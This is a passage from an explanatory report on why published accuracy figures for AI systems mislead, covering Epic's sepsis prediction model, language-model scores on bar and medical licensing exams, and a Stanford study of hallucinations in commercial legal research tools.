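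*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first version's performance came from this. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The researchers calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which checks the blood for bacteria, as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

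| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks excellent, but it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. The second row uses the usual method for testing such a model, and its result agrees with the 2021 one. Even this result overstates the model's performance, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the model does no better than chance, and its positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random.

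Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Records contain less information early in a stay, so any model would perform worse then. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The harder task could therefore account for roughly 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and reliance on what doctors had done for the other 0.06 or so. This split is rough and comes from one hospital, but the comparison suggests that before doctors suspected sepsis, Epic's 50 variables added almost nothing to what a basic model could predict.

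Doctors in two county emergency departments in Houston had alerts from the first version of the model on their screens throughout 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits there. They report a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts on septic patients came after the sepsis had begun.

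The 14.7% figure is 550 cases out of 3,730, but 5,433 patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. The calculation treats the other 1,703, who had an alert outside the six-hour window, as if they never had sepsis. Out of all 5,433 cases, 550 is 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1,126 alerts within the six hours before onset, which contradicts the 550 and would give 21%. Whichever count is right, the alerts gave timely warning of about a fifth of cases at most. The model may not account for all of the delay, because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart.

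The first version did better at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. It was tested there in the trial described earlier, in which a warning and a message to a pharmacist led to earlier antibiotics. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, and the hospital silenced them for the other 313, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Barey told Siwicki that the trial ended early because the approach was so effective. Trials that stop early on good results tend to overstate the benefit, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics. Still, the trial is a reason not to conclude from Michigan's 0.63 that the first version was useless everywhere.

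### A second version whose figures held up

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. A spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that Epic began work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared. The new version replaces the single formula with *gradient-boosted trees*, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data. Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset.

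That definition, Sepsis-3, requires a marked worsening of organ function around the time doctors suspect an infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In their 2026 test at four other health systems, Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters. Andrew Wong and Singh, who both took part in that test, had also worked on the 2021 paper critical of the model, so it would be hard to dismiss the result as biased toward Epic.

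Hospital studies also found results similar to Epic's less flattering figures. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own validation found a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. At the same sensitivity, Wong and colleagues found 13% to 26%, and Dutta and colleagues found 20% at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

The second version also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

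Comparing the old AUROC of 0.63 with the new 0.82 to 0.92 overstates the improvement, because the 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study also included people who came to an emergency department and went home. Many of those people are easy to recognise as low-risk, which raises the AUROC of any model. The fair comparison is with the first version on the same patients. Wong and colleagues ran that version silently in the background, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version scored higher at every site, but by less than the published headlines suggest.

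A second qualification is that the researchers excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no count is available yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% at Michigan to about 42%. Perhaps clinicians could see how ill most of them were without an alert, but hospitals should know that the model gives no reliable warning for these patients.

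All four health systems had retrained the model on their own records. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local training at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, and still got 0.86 when they used one score per stay. This result comes from only one network, but it suggests that the second version's results do not depend entirely on retraining.

### Why most alerts are still false

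An AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 is good, but 74% to 87% of alerts were false, depending on the site. This is because sepsis is rare, like the illness in the invented hospital earlier. About 41 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and 163 of the other 959, so only 13% of its alerts were correct.

Whether one true case in every eight alerts is acceptable depends on what staff must do in response. A nurse who spends two minutes checking each of eight patients to find one with a deadly illness has probably used the time well. Giving all eight strong antibiotics would be harder to justify. Dutta and colleagues found that the model was worth using only where false alarms do little harm, and that no threshold raised the positive predictive value above 50%.

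Hospitals also can't rely on an alert threshold chosen elsewhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory in Atlanta needed an alert at a score of 37, while Michigan needed one at 14. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluation, but that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

All these results count each hospital stay once, but staff see a new score from the model every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score.

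| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC per stay | AUROC per score | Correct alerts per stay | Correct alerts per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20% | 2% |

By this count, staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 high scores for each case of sepsis that developed within four hours. Some of the alerts counted as false were early, because an alert is counted as false even if the patient becomes septic ten hours later. Hospitals can also silence repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

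Tuttle and colleagues explain why evaluating a model by stay, rather than by individual score, makes it look better. For a patient who becomes septic, their per-stay method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any false alarm from earlier in the stay. For a patient who doesn't, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At a threshold of 25, they counted 6 false alerts for every true one when evaluating by stay and 24 when evaluating by score.

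Their AUROC of 0.62 per score is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 in the table, and below the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with an eight-hour window. Local training may explain some of the gap, but the method of calculation probably explains more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model had to rank patients who had been in hospital equally long. The other two studies appear to have pooled the hours. Sepsis usually starts early (at Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours), and scores also run high early, so a pooled figure gives the model credit for ranking a new arrival above somebody on their fifth day, which a doctor could do without software. But a hospital also has to decide which of all its patients to check first, and the pooled figure is a reasonable measure for that purpose.

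When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert at Tufts, the AUROC per score unexpectedly fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm first, and the silence that follows suppresses the later, correct alert. Researchers have no agreed way to score a model that keeps updating its predictions, and *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, a study of intensive care data, notes that their methods vary widely.

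### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters without showing its scores to staff, then judged the same scores by three common definitions. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, bases hospital quality reports on SEP-1. The CDC designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across the population.

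| Definition | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. They are lower than the 20% above because these thresholds catch more cases. A company could truthfully advertise an AUROC of either 0.85 or 0.94 for the same scores on the same patients. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, because it counts fewer than half as many cases.

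The choice of patients changed the figures even more than the choice of sepsis definition. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group about whom doctors are most likely to be unsure.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the second version lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. Their results support this less well than those of Wong and colleagues. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic order, so removing later scores could hardly have changed anything. Lactate tests do not determine that onset time, and when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75.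 But a separate measure of precision rose, which suggests that this step also changed which patients they were comparing, so leakage may not account for the whole fall.

Under Sepsis-3 as these studies apply it, a patient counts as septic only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore leaves out untreated cases. If the model had warned of such a case and the staff had ignored the warning, the study would have recorded a false alarm.

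## Licensing exams in medicine and law

A company can test a language model on a licensing exam with only a list of questions and an answer key, whereas researchers needed the records of tens of thousands of patients to test the sepsis model. Practice questions are easy to obtain, no expert is needed to grade multiple-choice answers, and people recognise the pass mark as the standard for a doctor or a lawyer. Exam scores therefore became a popular way to advertise language models in both professions.

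The pass mark also makes the scores easy to misread. Examiners set it for people who have spent years in medical or law school. Among these people, those who know the answers tend to have skills that the exam barely tests, such as getting a clear history from a frightened patient. A language model can have the knowledge without those skills, so the same score may mean less.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

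OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Many American states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, which draws half its points from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's score on this exam as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave GPT-4's score as 297, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

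The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for most of the other exams in its report, but not for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source and found that OpenAI's figure roughly matched a chart from Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February 2019.

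Most new graduates take the bar exam in July, and many February candidates failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score there was about 264 in February, against 282 in July. OpenAI's percentile therefore probably ranked GPT-4 against an unusually weak group.

Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups. For July candidates, he used a July chart published by Illinois. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve around the national average of 287.6, and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark.

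Out of 1,000 first-time candidates, GPT-4 would thus beat 620. But 310 of those 620 failed the exam. Of the 690 who passed, GPT-4 would beat only the other 310, or 45%. (His abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.)

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
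| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. OpenAI's phrase "the top 10% of test takers" most naturally refers to the July figure, which is 22 points lower than the one OpenAI advertised. The last row instead compares GPT-4 with people who go on to be lawyers. The essay figure in that row is probably a little too low, because Martínez assumed that nobody passes with an essay score under 135, but some candidates make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers.

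The essay score is also doubtful. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed rubric and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. The researchers who tested GPT-4 were lawyers without that training, and they compared its essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. Other lawyers did grade blinded samples for them, and gave marks at least as high. If proper grading had taken nine points off, GPT-4's essays would have dropped from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

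The multiple-choice score held up much better. When Martínez repeated the original method, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, against 75.7% in the first test. But its score varied with the instructions, from 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% when it was given worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates.

None of this undermines the claim that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the essay grades would have to be badly wrong for it to have failed. The percentile claim was the weak one, but *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) still gives "near the 90th percentile" as the result to beat, despite the correction.

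GPT-4 is long out of date, and more recent tests in law tend to use material other than licensing exams. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked models to apply legal rules with exceptions, such as who is eligible for a benefit. On a set of 20 deliberately tricky cases, Claude Opus 4.7 got two wrong and GPT-5.4 got one wrong. Several earlier results in the same project changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later with the same prompt, so even a carefully measured score may not hold for long.

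### Babylon and the British GP exam

Companies used exams this way before large language models. Babylon Health, a London company, offered video appointments with general practitioners (GPs) and an app that assessed symptoms. In June 2018 it announced that its software had scored 81% on practice questions for the exam that British doctors take to become GPs, against an average pass mark of 72%. Babylon presented the result as better than doctors' performance, but a pass mark is the minimum score a doctor needs to qualify.

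Babylon's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), reports a test of only 15 patient cases, based on practice questions. The correct condition was among the software's top three suggestions in 13 of them (86.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. Naming three conditions is also easier than choosing one, as a multiple-choice exam requires. And the researchers typed in all the patient information from each question, so the test did not measure how well the software could get that information by asking.

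The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that revision questions do not necessarily represent the real paper, and called the comparison with its candidates dubious. Later that year three researchers, including Coiera, argued in *The Lancet* that Babylon's study gave no convincing evidence that the software would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do worse. These objections are sound, but Babylon's failure to prove its claim does not mean the software was bad. The company went public in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023. Because it had been losing a great deal of money, its collapse is not evidence about the software's accuracy either.

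### From 86% to 100% on American medical questions

American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. The company OpenEvidence offers doctors an AI that uses the medical literature to answer questions. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2023) announced that its AI was the first to score above 90% on the exam, compared with 86% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 and 59% for ChatGPT. It also said that single-point differences between models matter a great deal.

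On its website, OpenEvidence advertised its lead in relative terms, as 77% fewer errors than ChatGPT and 24% fewer than GPT-4. If ChatGPT got 41% of the questions wrong, OpenEvidence got about 9% wrong and GPT-4 about 12%. OpenEvidence's lead over GPT-4 was therefore about three questions in a hundred.

Two years later, OpenEvidence (2025) announced "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, the company had spent six months on a more advanced reasoning model, and it launched a free tool for medical students at the same time.

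No AI had taken the actual medical licensing exam. Trust AI's *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025) reports a score on "the same 324-question benchmark" on which Trust AI's product for dentists had also scored 100%. Dendritic Health, which makes a study aid, also claims 100%, on sets of 94, 109 and 122 questions for the exam's three steps (325 in all). The test is no longer useful for choosing between these products and the best medical AI, because they can all get the same score.

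Independent researchers got a lower figure for OpenEvidence on similar questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and three general-purpose models on the same 500 questions. The questions were drawn at random from MedQA, a large public collection of USMLE-style questions.

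| Product | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% |

Bad luck cannot explain the gap between 100% and 89.6%. A product that gets 324 new questions right would be expected to get no more than about 1% wrong in the long run, and OpenEvidence got about 52 of the 500 wrong. But the two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the questions were different and the system behind the 100% may not be the one that answers doctors on the website. For a doctor deciding whether to rely on that website, the 89.6% is the more relevant figure. (It also seems to be roughly where the company was in 2023.)

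A later version of the comparison, in *Nature Medicine*, used newer general models, which again came out ahead. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence replied that other models had already seen the public benchmark questions in training. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenEvidence's own 100% score, since several vendors had access to what appears to be the same set of questions.

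### Changing the answer options

If a test question was in the training data, a model may remember the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Outsiders can rarely check whether a question was included, because the leading developers do not publish their training data. But outsiders can change the questions and test the model again. If the model understands the medicine, changes that keep the medical content the same should have little effect on its accuracy.

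*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was the correct choice, which left 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped by 9 percentage points and Llama-3.3-70B by 38. Another model scored 93% on the original questions, the same as DeepSeek-R1, but dropped to 59%, so the ordinary exam score did not reveal a large difference between the two.

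Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. That probably explains part of the decline, but the altered questions are also harder. Exams teach candidates to pick the best option on the list, and choosing "none" requires being confident that every other option is wrong. Doctors might lose points too, but the study did not test any.

The models in that study are now old. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on 100 MedQA questions. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model current in autumn 2026, on a set that includes 115 questions whose correct answer is "None of the above".

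| Model | Right answer on the list | "None" is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 74% |

The four models that Afrasyab tested lost between 2 and 10 points, much less than most of the 2025 models. The instructions helped them by warning that the answer might be missing. On the other hand, Afrasyab made the changes by an automatic rule. In the earlier study, the clinician's check had removed 32 of 100 questions, presumably because many had another defensible option, so some of the newer models' errors may have been acceptable answers.

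GPT-6 Sol had no such warning, which may be why it did worse than the older GPT-5.5. Its two figures also come from different questions, so the 21-point gap does not precisely measure how much the change lowered its accuracy. The same test included 162 unanswerable questions, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of these. A warning would probably help a lot, since the older GPT-4o went from 3.7% to around half when its instructions said that some questions might have no answer.

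GPT-6 Sol may be able to recognise a nonsensical question even though it answered these, because an exam rewards a guess over a blank. But it gave a probability of at least 90% to 180 of the 237 answers it got wrong, so a doctor could not have used its stated confidence to spot most of the errors.

Other changes to the test affect scores less than they used to. When Afrasyab shuffled the answer options, accuracy moved by at most 4 points, and by less than 1 point on a larger set of 300 questions. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) told 16 older models that more than one option might be correct, and the median score fell from 86% to 80%.

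### Taking away the picture

Some medical questions include an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of a rash. If a model can answer these questions without the image, its score is weak evidence of how well it reads images.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, tested GPT-5 on picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail to allow a good guess, so the researchers picked out 175 that clinicians agreed no one could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

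The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score dropped to 20%. This is some evidence against GPT-5 having simply memorised the answers, since a memorised diagnosis would still have been among the options. It seems more likely that the original options gave the answer away, either because they had something in common or because together they identified the question. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, so it did get information from the pictures.

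In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the picture in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, but in many cases the model apparently failed to adjust its answer to the new picture.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions when the images were withheld, because it usually declined to answer. A leaderboard would rank that last in the group, but a hospital would want software to decline if it had not received the scan.

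Newer models have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and more on the medical benchmarks. The figure overstates the problem a little because it includes answers that would be right by chance. In a separate test without images, the models often described the missing picture in detail, as though they had seen it.

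In that study, Asadi and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, which could not process images, on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it outscored the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could do this without reading X-rays because it had learned how the people and programs that wrote the questions tended to write them.

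Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised the models' scores, which suggests that the models had been trained on these question sets. The effect could come from memorized answers or from familiarity with the style of the questions, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

The evidence on contamination is thinner in law. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that nobody can judge GPT-4's bar result without knowing what was in its training data, which OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI reported checking its benchmarks for contamination, but outsiders could not repeat the checks. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tested other models on bar questions and also could not guarantee that the questions were new to the models.

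### What a high score does show

The scores are still informative despite these problems. Contamination, for example, cannot account for all of a high score. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025, and the models answered between 95.6% and 97.2% correctly. The 2025 exam was too new to have been copied as widely as the 2019 one. Even if the 2025 exam supplied half the questions and all of the lowest scorer's 35 or so errors, that model would still have answered about 91% of the 2025 questions correctly.

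A score in the nineties on new questions is good evidence that a model knows most of what medical students have to learn and can usually apply it to a written case that supplies all the relevant facts. A model that scored 60% would be a poor choice for answering doctors' questions, but a score in the nineties is only a minimum requirement, and most leading models now meet it. The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues was small enough to be due to chance, so a buyer learns little from which of two such products scores higher.

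A correct answer can also come with unreliable references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* gave GPT-5 a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, and it scored higher than the average senior trainee. When its answer was right, its reasoning was usually good. But a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some attached to correct answers. Marking the exam by answer key would have missed all of them, and doctors and lawyers who look things up with such a product often need the source as much as the answer.

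## Independent testing of commercial legal research tools

In 2023, the companies behind the main American legal databases began selling research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents. They told lawyers that this method dealt with hallucination. In spring 2024, a Stanford-led team tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the responses contained a false statement or a citation that did not support the text.

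### What the vendors promised

Casetext, a legal technology company, told lawyers that CoCounsel, its assistant built on GPT-4, "does not make up facts" because it answers from reliable legal sources or not at all. Its makers wrote on JD Supra that they had spent more than 4,000 hours testing and refining it, using about 30,000 legal questions, before they considered it safe to launch. A buyer cannot tell from the number of questions how many answers were wrong.

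Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, bought Casetext for $650 million. It said of its own tool, "We avoid [hallucinations]", crediting Westlaw's content and built-in checks. In February 2024 one of its executives said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis, the other large database company, launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?*, the published version of the Stanford study, and found no clear evidence for them from any of the three companies.

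The statements differ considerably if taken literally. Casetext's covers every fact in an answer, so one invented fact would refute it. Thomson Reuters's promise depends on what it meant by hallucination, and its executives did not agree. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

The LexisNexis promise covers only the links, so it holds as long as each one opens a real legal document, even if that document has nothing to do with the sentence before it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school desegregation ruling, in reply to every question. Further down in its launch text, LexisNexis said more carefully that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations", as quoted in Practice Source's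 *Bad Trip Maan!*. Even the narrow promise may have failed at times, since one user reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that, besides a working link, a legal citation needs a source that applies in the right jurisdiction, is current, has the legal status that the tool gives it, and supports the statement. LexisNexis checked its citations against Shepard's, its service for flagging cases that later courts have overruled. This check helps show whether a case is still good law, but not whether it supports the statement it is cited for.

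### How the Stanford team tested the tools

The researchers preregistered the study by publicly filing their questions before running the test, so they could not quietly drop questions that the tools answered well. They had already tried one question on a tool, and they reworded a few others during the test, but leaving out the reworded ones hardly changed the results.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
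|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case that treats absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels as theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular court opinion |

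People with legal expertise scored each response by hand. Any factual error made the whole response incorrect. They labeled a response *hallucinated* if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support its main points, *accurate* if it was correct and properly supported, and *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.

To check the scoring, another person rescored 48 of the responses without seeing the earlier labels. The labels matched for 41 of them (85.4%). That much disagreement could change a tool's rate by a few percentage points, but it could hardly reduce a 17% rate to nearly zero.

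| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows why a low hallucination rate can mislead. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, had the same 17% rate as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it failed to give a complete answer to most questions. Almost half of the complete answers it did give were wrong or badly sourced.

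The researchers also tested GPT-4 without any legal database. It hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to Blake (2026), in *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI*. All three legal tools hallucinated less often overall, but Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged GPT-4, because the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to express uncertainty.

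The gap in hallucination rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be luck. With 202 questions, the margin of error puts the rate at roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw. But Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave it more chances to make an error, and one error was enough for a response to count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same number of errors per word as before, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap.

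These results contradict what a lawyer would probably have understood by "hallucination-free". They do not strictly refute LexisNexis's claim, because many of the errors the study counted have nothing to do with whether a link opens a real document. Thomson Reuters's "nearly zero" is consistent with the results only if "hallucination" means an invented source.

### Where the answers went wrong

Magesh and colleagues describe asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia, and gave a genuine citation. It went wrong at three points:

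- **Retrieval.** The database could not contain an opinion by Wilgarten, but the search returned something anyway. The researchers think it chose this case because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times.
- **Reading.** A judge named Brinkema wrote the decision. The tool attributed it to Wilgarten, and then described it in a way that suggested a third judge, Ellis, whose earlier ruling was part of the background.
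- **Reasoning.** The tool did not act on this contradiction, which should have been a sign that the case did not answer the question. It also called the decision notable, although it was unpublished and only one later case outside the same dispute had cited it.

The tools made similar mistakes with real cases, which lawyers ask about more often than fictional judges. According to Westlaw's tool, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. The search had found the right case, but the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, and the model presented this as the court's own position.

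The two main products tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. One hallucination could have several causes. Lexis+ AI might therefore have benefited more from better search, and Westlaw from a stronger language model. The researchers had to infer the causes because the tools list the documents they find but don't show which passages reach the model.

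Automatic citation checks can miss or even hide such errors. In a trial question before the main study, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. The case it cited was real, and Shepard's gave it a positive mark because no court had overturned it. But the tool relied on that case's description of an older ruling, which the Supreme Court had overturned.

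Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, a lawyer would read the bad law without seeing the warning.

### The dispute over access

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the Stanford team for access to its main research tool, AI-Assisted Research. The first version of the study, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* announced on 23 May 2024, therefore tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. This product searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not the full body of cases and statutes, so it had little chance of answering many of the questions. However, Thomson Reuters did market this collection of articles for general legal research.

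LexisNexis used this first version in its marketing, stating in a headline that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. The ratio was correct (65% against about 20%), but it compared LexisNexis's main tool with a more limited Thomson Reuters one.

After the study came out, Thomson Reuters gave the team access to its main tool, AI-Assisted Research. The team ran its questions on the tool within days and published an update on 30 May. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, so the complaint that the team had tested the wrong product was fair. LexisNexis's tool was now accurate about one and a half times as often as Thomson Reuters's, down from more than three times. But AI-Assisted Research also hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

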